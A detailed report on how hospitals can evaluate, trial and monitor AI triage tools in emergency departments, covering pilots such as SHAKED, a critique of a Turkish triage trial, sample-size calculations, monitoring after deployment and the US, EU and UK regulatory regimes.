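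DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline, sets out what researchers should report about this kind of early live test, including the version of the tool, the training its users had, how it fitted into their work, how often they followed its advice, and any errors or harm. CONSORT-AI is the equivalent guideline for randomised trials. Both cover reporting, so a study can comply fully and still find that the tool is dangerous. A supplier therefore cannot use compliance with DECIDE-AI as proof that a tool is safe.

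Pilots are good at finding practical faults. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a one-month pilot in which 28 senior physicians tried a language model inside their hospital's record system. Eighteen used it daily and five gave up after a first look. The launch icon was missing for some patients, and the model sometimes failed to retrieve documents. The team enabled the complete system only in the last week, so most of the usage figures come from a reduced version. Because the team collected no patient outcomes, the pilot provides no evidence about safety.

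*Bridging the Gap* reviews another pilot, in a Canadian emergency department. Patients answered questions on a tablet, and the software identified their main complaint and any warning signs. It connected poorly with the hospital's other systems, so staff had to print its output and hand it to the physician, which they did not always do. A test of the software's accuracy would have counted a correct warning as a success even if no physician read it.

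### The SHAKED pilot

SHAKED is a decision support system for emergency physicians at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, Israel. It uses several language models to suggest diagnoses and treatments, so it does more than triage. *Nature Medicine* published the pilot results in August 2026, and *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) gives the main figures.

The pilot followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with the tool, but that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.077).

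The safety results are encouraging, but they don't rule out uncommon harm. One of 100 outputs was inappropriate, so the true rate could be as high as 5%. No adverse events were recorded, but even if all 1,138 patients had been in the unit with the tool, the true rate could be as high as about one in 380. Fewer patients were actually exposed, so the upper limit is higher than that.

Physicians' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Use also fell within shifts. The odds that a physician would open the tool fell by 28% with each extra hour on duty. At that rate, a physician who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

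Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but the figures don't establish that. The department may also be fuller late in a shift, and physicians may be finishing work on patients whose treatment they have already planned. A decline within each shift also can't explain a decline over four weeks, unless the shifts changed. Use may have fallen over that period because the novelty wore off or because physicians learned which cases the tool helped with. The odds that they would use it were still about three times as high for radiology consultations.

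Use of a tool that predicts which patients will return to hospital declined in a similar way. *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool* suggests this was probably because readmission is rare, so staff seldom saw the tool prove useful, and because the hospital cut back on training and promotion when COVID-19 arrived. The first problem could also reduce the use of triage tools, because a nurse may work for weeks before the tool catches a critically ill patient the nurse would have missed.

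Low use also makes an effect harder to detect. If the tool saved 20 minutes every time a physician used it, the average saving across all patients would be about 14 minutes at 68% use and 6 minutes at 30%. The finding of no difference in length of stay therefore applies to the tool as physicians used it. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool needs to know its effect under those conditions, although the result might change if engineers made the tool quicker to use.

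The two units may also have differed in ways unrelated to the tool. Syfrah (2025) reproduces a registry entry that appears to describe the same study, since the hospital, lead investigator and main outcome all match. It lists the study as observational, which would mean that patients were not randomly assigned to the units.

Shahar Shelly, who developed SHAKED, has claimed much larger benefits. He told the Israeli news site ynet that the system had cut an hour from the time to admission and 25 minutes from specialist consultations (Hadar (2026), in *משבץ מדומה לחשד להתעללות*). Those figures may cover different months from the pilot, and time to admission excludes everyone who went home. A buyer should ask which patients the figures cover and what Shelly compared them with.

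### Comparing before and after

Many hospitals compare the months before they introduce a tool with the months after. This costs little and includes every patient, but it cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of everything else that changed.

Hospitals often buy a triage tool after a bad winter, when waits would probably fall anyway. A hospital's median wait might drop from 90 minutes in February to 60 in May, after the tool arrives. If a similar hospital without the tool went from 85 minutes to 65 over the same months, the end of winter probably accounts for 20 of the 30 minutes. The remaining 10 are a better estimate of the tool's effect, as long as nothing else changed at only one of the hospitals.

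The TriageGO study compared each department with its own past in this way. Headlines tend to omit the distinction. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) claims in its title that the tool "led to" better triage and patient flow, which a comparison without a control group can't establish.

### Why patients in one queue affect each other

In a drug trial, researchers usually randomise individual patients because one patient's tablet does not affect another patient. But patients in a waiting room share doctors, beds and scanners.

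Suppose four equally ill patients arrive together and each needs 15 minutes with the only doctor on duty. Without a tool, they wait 0, 15, 30 and 45 minutes, an average of 22.5 minutes. If a trial randomises two of them to a tool that marks them as more urgent, the doctor sees those two first.

| | Waits | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two patients with the tool | 0 and 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Two patients without it | 30 and 45 minutes | 37.5 minutes |
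| All four | 0, 15, 30 and 45 minutes | 22.5 minutes |

The tool would appear to save 30 minutes per patient in the trial, even though the department as a whole had saved no time. If the hospital then used the tool for everyone, the apparent benefit would disappear, because patients triaged with it could no longer move ahead of patients triaged without it.

The same thing can happen with safety. Suppose the tool correctly moves a woman with internal bleeding ahead of a man with sepsis, who is in the control group. She does better and he does worse, and both changes make the tool look better in the trial. The trial can also underestimate the tool's benefit. If the tool sends patients with minor injuries to a fast track and frees a doctor, everyone's wait gets shorter, including the control group's.

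Both groups also share nurses. A nurse who has seen the tool flag a fast pulse in 50 patients may pay closer attention to the next patient's pulse, even if that patient is in the control group.

Randomising individuals makes more sense when one patient's result barely affects another's care. For example, a trial could randomly show or hide an alert during each emergency call if enough ambulances are available.

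### Randomising days, departments or starting dates

A hospital can avoid most of the queue problem by giving the tool to everyone in the department or to no one, for example by switching it on and off by day in random order. The Mayo Clinic compared whole days in a study of a model that predicts admission. A registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2023) lists 141 days with the scores displayed to a special triage team and 141 days with them hidden. The main outcome was the share of each day's patients whom that team saw and sent home. The entry does not describe how the clinic chose the days. This matters because showing the scores on quiet days and hiding them on busy ones would make the tool look more effective than it is.

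Comparing days within one department removes fixed differences between hospitals. But patients who arrive at 23:00 may still be waiting when the tool switches off at midnight, and nurses still remember what they learned from the tool on days when it is off. The evaluator can leave out the hours around each switch. Using blocks of a week or a month reduces the number of switches but leaves fewer blocks to compare.

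Another option is to randomise whole departments, so that some have the tool throughout and others never do. Their queues are separate, and the seasons affect both groups equally. Finding enough departments is difficult. With only three in each group, a single department that loses half its senior nurses can determine the result.

Hospitals that want every department to have the tool eventually can randomise the order in which departments start using it, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. For example, six departments might all begin without the tool, with one switching to it each month. Researchers can compare departments that have switched with those still waiting in the same month, and each department with its own past. Because most of the data on care with the tool come from the later months, the analysis must adjust for changes over time. The design also carries a safety risk, because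 the number of patients exposed to the tool grows every month. Before each department switches, a group independent of the supplier should review the critical patients who were missed and be able to stop the switch.

| Design | What it can rule out | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Small supervised pilot | Common technical faults and frequent harm | Too few critical patients to reveal rarer harm |
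| Before and after | Lasting differences between hospitals | Seasons, staffing and training |
| Randomisation by patient | Systematic differences between the two groups on arrival | A shared queue and shared nurses |
| Randomisation by day | Lasting differences between departments | Effects that carry over to the next day |
| Randomisation by department | A shared queue, and seasons that affect everyone | Chance differences when there are few departments |
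| Random starting dates | Lasting differences between departments, and changes common to all of them | Changes over time that differ between departments |

### The Turkish trial of 18,000 patients

The largest reported gain from AI triage comes from a trial at a state hospital in Istanbul. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, reports that nurses triaged 18,000 adults between 10 October and 1 November 2024, a third of them with each of three systems. These were ESI, the Manchester scale and Infermedica, software that asks about symptoms and recommends a category.

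| | Infermedica | ESI | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Average wait for a doctor | 14.95 minutes | 25.06 minutes | 34.94 minutes |
| Complications | 4.42% | 7.15% | 10.25% |
| Patients classed as "poor risk" | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Harmful triage errors | 0.93% | 2.17% | 2.70% |
| Average satisfaction (range) | 9 (8–10) | 8 (7–9) | 7 (6–8) |

The reported odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester scale. There are good reasons to doubt both that the difference is real and that the software caused it.

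The paper contradicts itself about how patients were randomised. According to the paper, a computer drew the patients from all eligible visits in the study period and then divided them among the three systems. The list of eligible visits would not be complete until the period ended, but a nurse has to know which system to use when a patient arrives. Elsewhere the paper describes the study as observational. The ethics committee approved it in June 2025, seven months after the last patient was seen, as an analysis of routine records with no intervention beyond standard care. Standard care at this hospital is a three-colour scale, which is not one of the systems the nurses reportedly used.

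The Manchester group also had twice as many poor-risk patients as the Infermedica group. Randomisation should have prevented this, and chance can't plausibly produce a gap that large in groups of 6,000. Boğa defines poor risk by severely abnormal vital signs, life-threatening symptoms or a need for immediate treatment, and applies the same definition to all three groups. Either the Manchester patients were sicker from the start, which would explain some of their deaths, or the triage system influenced who was classed as poor risk, in which case the category was not a common standard.

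The trial excluded anyone with unstable vital signs or an immediate need for lifesaving treatment, so it should have included few poor-risk patients. But 2,404 of the 18,000 patients were classed as poor risk.

The number of deaths is even harder to believe. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.32 to 0.47, which is narrow enough to require many deaths. Working backwards from it gives roughly 370 deaths in the Manchester group and 150 in the Infermedica group. That would mean about one in 16 patients in the Manchester group died before leaving the department, although the trial excluded patients who were unstable on arrival. The paper's definition of "recovered" also includes patients who died in the department, which is presumably a mistake in the text.

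Two physicians checked 300 records from each group for triage errors. A rate of 0.93% would require 2.8 errors in 300 records, which is impossible. The published table instead gives 57 errors among 6,000 patients, and its P-values seem to have been calculated as if all 6,000 had been reviewed. The rates imply about three errors in 300 records for one group and eight in 300 for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

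The satisfaction scores are also odd. All scores in the Infermedica group were 8 or higher, while all those in the Manchester group were 8 or lower. In each group, the mean and spread are almost exactly what would result if patients had chosen three neighbouring scores equally often, a pattern that is rare in answers from thousands of people leaving a crowded emergency department.

The waiting times have the same queue problem, because all three groups shared a department, which had about 51,000 other visits in the same 23 days. The average of the three waits is 25 minutes, the same as the ESI group's, so the figures are consistent with Infermedica patients overtaking Manchester patients without any reduction in the overall wait. The paper doesn't explain how doctors chose whom to see next when nurses had sorted patients on three different scales.

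The trial's scale is hard to reconcile with a single author and no declared funding. It would have required nurses to complete 24 hours of training, supervisors on every shift, 12,800 satisfaction surveys, 900 record reviews and six months of legal follow-up. Boğa also warns several times that the study can't establish cause and effect. These faults don't show that Infermedica is unsafe, but they are serious enough that hospitals should give the trial no weight until independent statisticians have checked the patient-level data.

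### Accurate tools that did not improve care

The best-known disappointing result comes from emergency calls in Copenhagen. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services* (Blomberg et al., 2021) tested software that monitored calls for signs of cardiac arrest. On its own, the software detected 85.0% of confirmed arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers without its help. When it flagged a suspected arrest, the study randomized whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

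The software flagged 5,242 calls, of which 654 were confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%). Those who did not see it recognised 304 of 336 (90.5%). The difference of 2.6 percentage points could be due to chance (95% confidence interval about −2 to 7).

Alerts had limited room to help because the trial could include only calls that the software had flagged, and dispatchers without alerts missed just 32 of the 336 arrests on those calls. The software's higher sensitivity mattered less than it seemed, because dispatchers also recognised most of the arrests it flagged. About seven in eight alerts were false, which gave dispatchers a reason to trust their own judgement. The trial shows that a tool can outperform staff by a clear margin and still add little to what they do, although it does not rule out a gain of several percentage points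 from alerts.

The LungIMPACT trial tested software that moves suspicious chest X-rays up the radiologist's list, and the software also failed to improve care. Waiting for the X-ray to be read is only one of the delays before a diagnosis. If the software brings the reading forward by two days but the next free CT appointment is three weeks away, the patient still gets the scan on the same date. A prioritisation tool can help only if the later steps can start earlier too.

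A triage tool can lose its benefit in the same gradual way. Suppose nurses miss 20 of every 100 critically ill patients, and a tool correctly flags 14 of those 20. If nurses looked at its recommendations as often as SHAKED's physicians opened theirs at the start of the pilot, they would see about ten of the 14 flags. By the end, they would see about four. If they accepted half of the flags they saw, the number of missed patients would fall from 20 to 15 at first, but only to 18 by the end. Some of the patients identified this way would still have to wait for a bed.

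Some tools have brought benefits. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reviews 20 studies, eight of them in live or prospective settings. In one of these eight, software that detected major heart attacks in real time shortened patients' wait between arrival and the procedure to reopen the blocked artery. The review also reports fewer deaths among high-risk patients in work across several sites, even though the tools were less accurate there than in earlier tests on records. Most of the eight studies took place at a single centre, and a prospective study need not have a control group, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial.

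The heart attack result is plausible because a hospital that treats heart attacks usually has a team ready to act on the diagnosis, so an earlier warning can start treatment sooner. Before a trial, the evaluator should therefore write down what staff will do differently after a correct warning, then record the time of each step during the trial. If the trial finds no benefit, the evaluator can use those times to tell whether staff missed the warning, rejected it, or acted on it and found no free bed.

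### How many patients it takes to rule out harm

To show that a triage tool is safe, a hospital has to show that the tool doesn't increase the number of critically ill patients who are missed. A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show this, because a small study will usually miss a real increase. The evaluator must choose the largest increase the hospital would tolerate and enroll enough patients to rule out a larger one. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority trial.

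Suppose nurses miss 20% of critical patients without the tool, and the hospital wants to rule out an increase of 3 percentage points or more. It accepts a 2.5% chance of passing a tool that really does raise the rate by 3 points. It also wants an 80% chance of passing a tool that makes no difference. The number of critical patients needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.03² ≈ 2,790.

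The 1.96 comes from the 2.5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. If 3% of visits are by critically ill patients, each group needs about 93,000 visits, or 186,000 in total. A department that sees 150 patients a day would take almost three and a half years to collect them.

The limit of 3 percentage points isn't especially strict, because it would allow 84 more of 2,790 critical patients to be missed. Halving it to 1.5 points would require four times as many patients.

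Those figures assume that every patient provides independent information. Patients in one department resemble each other because they share nurses, doctors and local habits, so a trial that randomises departments needs more patients. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of critical patients per department and *ρ* is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between departments.

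Even a small *ρ* has a large effect. If it is 0.01, a department contributes less information than 100 independent patients would, however long the trial runs. Ten departments per group would therefore be equivalent to fewer than 1,000 independent patients per group, short of the required 2,790. The theoretical minimum is 28 departments per group. With 40 per group, each department would need about 229 critical patients, or 51 days of visits at 150 a day. The whole trial would include about 611,000 visits.

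Switching the tool on and off by day is much more efficient, because each department serves as its own comparison. A day with 150 visits has only four or five critical patients, so with the same *ρ* of 0.01 between days, the correction adds less than 4% to the sample size. Twenty departments could finish in about 64 days. This works only if nurses return to their old way of triaging on days without the tool. The trial should check this by tracking whether their results on those days drift.

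In either design, reviewers who don't know whether the tool was used to triage a patient should decide who was critical and who was missed, using the same rules for both groups.

### Studies that report only waiting times

A waiting-time study can be far smaller. If waits vary with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, about 565 patients per group are enough to detect a ten-minute change with 80% power, ignoring clustering. If 3% of patients are critical, each group would contain about 17 critical patients, and nurses would miss three or four of them on average. The confidence interval for the difference in the miss rate would extend about 27 percentage points in each direction, so the study could not distinguish a tool that prevented nearly every miss from one that doubled the number of misses.

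The SHAKED pilot was about this size, and length of stay was the main outcome in its apparent registration. The registered target of 20,000 participants would still be too small to rule out a three-point increase in the miss rate. Two groups of 10,000 visits would have about 300 critical patients each, enough to rule out an increase of about nine points. The TriageGO before-and-after study, with 174,648 visits, was close to the necessary size.

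A shorter average wait can also hide harm. If 970 patients each wait five minutes less and 30 critically ill patients each wait 30 minutes more, the average wait for all 1,000 falls by about four minutes. Reporting only the average would make this look like an improvement. Studies should at least report critical patients' waits separately, along with the number of critical patients in each study group and how many of them were missed.

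Few hospitals alone can run a trial large enough to rule out a 3-point increase, but several can combine their results if they agree on one protocol and one definition of a missed critical patient. A hospital that has measured only waiting times can report that patients waited less, but it has no basis for telling staff that the tool is safe.

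## Monitoring after the tool is in use

After a trial ends, a hospital may use the tool for years while its patients, staff and software change. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, 2024) describes how a Mayo Clinic team monitors Control Tower, a model that identifies inpatients who may need palliative care. Four team members take monthly turns checking the model every Monday and Thursday, which takes five to ten minutes if nothing is wrong.

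Most of the errors the team found were in the computer systems around the model. The team's log from 2019 to 2023 includes an unannounced server restart, failures after an upgrade of the medical record software, and a database change that broke one of the model's queries. A triage tool needs faster checks because a nurse uses its output within minutes. Software should monitor the data feed continuously, and a named person should review the wider results each week.

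### What to track each week

| Measure | Why it matters | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs, delays and outages | The tool may be working from incomplete data | A hospital-wide average can hide a fault on one shift |
| Share of patients at each triage level | A sudden change can reveal a fault before outcomes are known | Epidemics and holidays also change it |
| Override rate, by nurse and shift | A fall may mean that nurses have stopped checking | One nurse's weekly figure varies a lot by chance |
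| Under-triage found on review | It is the most direct sign of danger | Critical patients are few |
| Unplanned escalation from the waiting room | Some of these patients should have had a more urgent level on arrival | More frequent rechecks find more of them |

The Mayo team's records show why someone should check the inputs even when the software reports no error. The team noticed that troponin tests, which detect heart damage, were gradually becoming less common in the inputs. Doctors were still ordering the tests, but the results had started to arrive under a new code that the model didn't recognise. The team fixed this by linking the new code to the old input.

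If a nurse triages 100 patients a week and overrules the tool for 10% of them, her weekly count of overrides will vary between about 4 and 16 by chance alone. A steady fall in her override rate from 10% to 2% over several months is worth investigating, but it could mean that the tool has improved, that she trusts it too much, or that she no longer looks at its recommendations, as happened with many physicians in the SHAKED pilot. The log should therefore record whether she opened each recommendation, and a senior nurse should review some of the cases in which she accepted it.

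To track escalations, the hospital should count every waiting patient whom staff move to a more urgent level, and every collapse. *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department* describes a department that compares triage charts with patients' outcomes every month and arranges more training where needed. The paper reports almost no critical events in that department's waiting room in more than three years. A department with so few events can't use them to measure gradual change, but it should investigate each one.

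All these measures should also be broken down by age, sex, ethnicity, language and site. *Guidelines and quality criteria for artificial intelligence-based prediction models in healthcare*, a review of published guidance, also includes user feedback in monitoring, and distinguishes monitoring by the developer and hospital from periodic audits by an independent party. Staff also need a quick way to report problems. Inera, which supplies Sweden's 1177 symptom assessment service, has one route for reporting serious ongoing faults and a separate form for past incidents.

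### Judging a tool that changes outcomes

Once staff treat patients earlier because of the tool, outcomes no longer show how accurate its predictions would have been if staff had not acted on them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model in this position as a victim of its own success.

Monitoring can overstate or understate a tool's accuracy. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that successful treatment makes a model's flags look less accurate than they are and its reassurances more accurate. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated a related problem with models that advise doctors to skip laboratory tests with predictable results. When doctors skip a test, nobody learns whether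 the prediction was right, and the tests they still order have results that are harder to predict. Monitoring only those tests understated the models' AUC by up to 20%, enough to make a hospital withdraw a good tool.

If staff treat nearly everyone the tool flags, a hospital that monitors only untreated patients to avoid the problem will have few high-risk patients left to check the tool's predictions against. This makes it harder to detect when those predictions have become wrong. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) used simulations in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* to examine how too much trust in a model can delay finding out that it has deteriorated.

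There are three partial remedies, and each has a cost.

**Recording the nurse's first judgement.** Nurses enter a triage level before seeing the recommendation, as in the simulation described earlier, which gives a continuing estimate of how they would triage without the tool. This takes extra time, so a department might do it for a random tenth of patients. If it sees 100 critical patients a month, that gives only about ten first judgements of critical patients each month. These judgements also become less independent of the tool if nurses learn to triage the way it does.

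**Blinded case review.** Reviewers judge urgency from what was known at triage, so later treatment doesn't change the right answer. If two nurses each spend three minutes on 60 cases a week, the review takes six hours of their combined time each week, before they discuss any disagreements. Weighted sampling, as in the silent trial, gets more information from each review, and *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) proposes a similar method for monitoring. The heavily sampled cases should now include patients the nurse moved to a less urgent level after seeing the recommendation.

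Monitoring can include cases, periods or sites where the tool is not used. Corbin and colleagues propose withholding a small random share of alerts. If the share is 5%, each withheld alert counts as 20 in the analysis. In their simulations, the method recovered the models' true performance. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) instead proposes setting aside a block of cases at regular intervals to test whether predictions are changing outcomes.

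If the same department withheld the tool from 5% of patients, that group would include about 60 critical patients a year. If nurses miss 8% of critical patients without the tool and 5% with it, the hospital should expect about two extra missed patients a year. Measuring that difference would require about 1,055 critical patients in each group, which would take more than 17 years at 60 a year. A single hospital can therefore use a small withheld group to check the tool's predictions, but not to learn whether the tool still prevents missed emergencies.

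*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares ways to choose which patients go without a tool. A random sample of patients gives the least biased data. Choosing whole hospitals keeps care consistent within each one, but makes care depend on where a patient lives. Asking for volunteers preserves patients' choice, but volunteers probably differ from other patients. Chislett and colleagues add that consent doesn't justify withholding a tool if that could directly harm patients.

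This objection is serious in triage. While it is unclear whether the tool helps, withholding it on random days is reasonable, and it gives nurses practice working without the tool in case of an outage. Once a good trial shows that the tool prevents missed emergencies, withholding it becomes much harder to defend. Ordinary outages are a poor substitute for planned periods without the tool, because they often happen at particular times. At Mayo, a nightly database update regularly interrupted the model's data.

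Another option is to adjust statistically for staff's actions. Feng and colleagues (2023) compared six monitoring methods that do this in simulations of a hospital readmission model. The most consistently powerful approach checked whether predicted risks were too extreme within groups of patients, and it often worked about as well on ordinary data as on randomised data. However, using ordinary data requires the strong assumption that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome. Triage records rarely do, because nurses don't write down everything they notice.

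### How long it takes to detect more missed emergencies

Suppose a department knows that nurses using the tool under-triage 5% of critical patients, and the true rate rises to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with the usual statistical test, reviewers need this many critical patients:

[1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.08 × 0.92)]² / 0.03² ≈ 480.

At 100 critical patients a month, this takes about five months. Over that time, nurses would miss about 38 critical patients instead of 24, and the change would still have a one-in-five chance of going undetected. The calculation assumes reviewers assess every critical patient. If they assess half, it takes about ten months.

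The calculation also assumes that the 5% baseline is known exactly. If the department has to estimate that rate from its own sample, it needs about 1,055 critical patients before the change and another 1,055 after it. The definition of under-triage must stay the same throughout. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* showed that studies define under-triage differently, so a department can't take its baseline from one of them.

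Detecting the same rise in a smaller group of patients would take impractically long. If one critical patient in ten needs an interpreter, it would take four years for those patients. The department should still publish the counts, and could pool them with counts from other hospitals that use the same version of the tool and the same definitions.

Weekly rates are even less informative. The department sees about 23 critical patients a week and would expect to miss one at the old rate and two at the new one. Even at the higher rate, about one week in seven would have no misses.

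A running total uses the data better. Feng and colleagues use a version called a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. For this department, the total could start at zero, fall by 0.065 for each critical patient reviewed and rise by 1 for each one missed, but never go below zero. At a miss rate of 5% it tends to fall, and at 8% it tends to rise. The hospital chooses the total that sets off an alarm. These are approximate results:

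| Alarm at a total of | Average time to detect a rise to 8% | Average time between false alarms at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 months | 1½ years |
| 8 | 4 months | 8 years |

Finding a real problem two months sooner justifies a false alarm every year and a half, provided that an alarm starts an investigation and doesn't automatically end the use of the tool.

### Writing a stopping rule

A rule to stop if under-triage rises significantly could leave a faulty tool in use for months. The hospital therefore needs other grounds for acting, including some that don't depend on counting patients.

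Control Tower's team uses four colours to tell clinicians about the model's condition. Blue means normal operation, and green means a minor change in layout. Yellow means there may be a problem, such as scores that are a day old, and red means staff should not use the model, for example because an input is missing entirely. A triage tool should turn red sooner, since a day-old score is no use for a patient who has just arrived. The nurse in charge should be able to switch the tool off at any hour without finding a manager.

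A single case can also justify pausing the tool. If a nurse moves a patient from level 1 to level 4 after seeing the recommendation, a senior clinician should review the case that day. If the cause could affect other patients, the tool should stay off until engineers fix the problem.

Early indicators can reveal a fault quickly because they use every visit. Suppose 25% of patients normally receive level 1 or 2, and the share falls to 22%. Detecting that change with 80% power takes about 1,600 visits, or two weeks in a department with 110 visits a day. But such a change may have a harmless cause, and a stable share doesn't prove safety, because the tool could miss more heart attacks while assigning more patients with sprained ankles to level 2. Okunola warns in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that indirect measures can miss clinically important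 changes, while measuring outcomes requires data that hospitals often lack.

A real rise in under-triage also doesn't prove that the tool caused it. The department may be more crowded or short of experienced nurses. Suppose nurses miss 8% of critical patients with the tool but would now miss 12% without it. Switching it off would make care worse. Investigators should therefore look at the nurses' recorded first judgements, read the missed cases and check whether the tool had recommended the right triage level.

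### What an update does to earlier evidence

An update may improve the tool, but the hospital can't assume that the old error rate still holds.

Retraining the tool on recent patients can remove useful signals. Suppose the tool correctly flags women with abdominal pain and a fast pulse, and early treatment prevents most of them from needing intensive care. A model retrained on those outcomes may learn to treat a fast pulse as harmless. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that updates can have this effect.

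Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose retraining only on patients who went without the tool's predictions. They argue that this limits the harm to a small group, whereas a badly retrained model affects everyone. Under their assumptions, total harm grows with the two-thirds power of the number of patients, so a population eight times as large would have four times the total harm, or half as much per patient. This favours retraining jointly across many hospitals over retraining separately at each one.

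Leaving a model unchanged has risks too. Feng and colleagues (2022) examined a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, their monitoring raised an alarm about the fixed version, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. They also show why a team must keep its retraining data separate from its monitoring data.

When a language model runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor can change the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters without changing the product's name. The contract should fix the version and require notice of any change. The hospital should also run the same 200 old triage notes through the tool every night, after first measuring how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. If about eight of the 200 triage levels usually differ from the previous night's and one night 40 do, someone should find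 out why before the next shift relies on the tool.

How much testing to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | Tests to repeat before nurses see the new version |
|---|---|
| Screen layout or wording of explanations | A short simulation with nurses, including wrong recommendations |
| Threshold | Missed patients and false alarms on recent reviewed cases |
| Data feed or laboratory codes | Software checks and a short silent run |
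| Retrained model, new language model or new instructions | Tests on records and by patient group, a silent trial, and a simulation with nurses |

For the largest changes, the hospital can run both versions on the same incoming patients while nurses see only the old version's results. If the versions disagree about 300 of 10,000 visits, reviewers can assess all 300. The new version should have to meet the limits set for the original tool, since small losses can add up over several updates. The hospital needs a new comparative trial if the update changes what nurses do, for instance by letting the tool assign low-urgency levels without them.

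### What hospitals have published

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review from July 2026, is the best overview of monitoring in practice. The reviewers screened 628 records and included 18 studies. Only a few of these monitored a tool in live use, most of them in radiology and all in high-income countries. The studies of language models took place before deployment, so they provide no evidence that monitoring such a model works.

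Several of the studies found problems that an overall accuracy figure would not have shown. In one, calibration worsened while the model's ranking of patients stayed fairly stable. In another, false alarms varied with the scanner's manufacturer. But the review found no trial comparing monitoring methods, so nobody knows which, if any, makes patients safer. The review also left out regulators' databases and suppliers' own reports, which may record some failures.

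The published follow-up study closest to triage concerns a model that predicts hospital admission, which six Mayo Clinic emergency departments introduced between January and May 2023. In *Real-World Performance of Emergency Department Admission Prediction Ai Model*, Ryu, Hinton and colleagues analysed the most recent six months of data. The AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.86 across the sites and from 0.82 to 0.83 across the months, and they concluded there was no evidence of drift.

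These results are reassuring about how well the model ranks patients by their chance of admission, but they don't show how many critically ill patients it would miss. The summary of this conference abstract also gives no calibration results. The monthly figures combine all six sites. Rochester had 34,038 visits and Lake City only 1,524, so a fault in Lake City could leave the combined figure almost unchanged.

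### Repairs and withdrawals

While reviewing reports of patient safety events, England's national safety team learned that older versions of an emergency department triage tool gave different priorities from newer ones, particularly for adults and children with sepsis. The tool may not have used AI. According to NHS England's *Ensuring timely updates to clinical risk assessment and management triage tools*, regional teams asked hospitals to check that they had a reliable process for installing critical upgrades. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine also asked its safety leads to check which versions their hospitals were using. Some clinicians might still have been using older versions after newer ones were available, so a hospital should log the version with every recommendation.

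Vårdfokus' *Merjobb för sjuksköterskorna när chattbot sköter rådgivning* (2024) reports that a Swedish region suspended the chat service 1177 Direkt in May 2024 because it lacked resources. A union representative at a health centre said that a chat took 20 minutes, compared with an average of eight for a telephone call. At those rates, 30 chats a day would take six more hours of staff time than 30 calls.

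There seems to be no public account of a hospital withdrawing an AI triage tool because monitoring showed harm to patients. This is weak evidence of safety, because hospitals have little incentive to publish such failures and many may not review enough critical patients to find them.

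## What regulators require in the US, the EU and the UK

Regulators mostly examine the triage tool and its maker. They leave it to the hospital to find out how the tool performs in its own department, although a buyer may assume that a regulator has already checked whether the tool is safe. None of the three regimes sets a maximum share of urgent patients that a triage tool may miss.

The rules are easier to follow with one product in mind. An invented tool, sold to emergency departments, reads a patient's age, chief complaint, known illnesses and a single set of vital signs. It then shows the triage nurse one recommended level and a two-sentence explanation, and the nurse makes the final decision. This is roughly where it stands in October 2026:

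| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the rules cover it? | Probably, as a medical device | Yes, as a medical device and as high-risk AI | Yes, as a medical device |
| Evidence before sale | Usually a comparison with a similar device already on the market | A clinical evaluation, which an outside body checks | Clinical evidence, which the maker may be able to assess itself |
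| What the hospital must show | No general duty to test accuracy locally | Trained oversight and suitable input data, probably from December 2027 | In the English NHS, a safety case for its own installation |
| Who must monitor | Mainly the maker | The maker, and later the hospital too | The maker, and in the English NHS the hospital too |

### When US law exempts decision support

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, exempts some decision support. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

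- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals or patterns from monitoring equipment.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health care professional or gives that person recommendations.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

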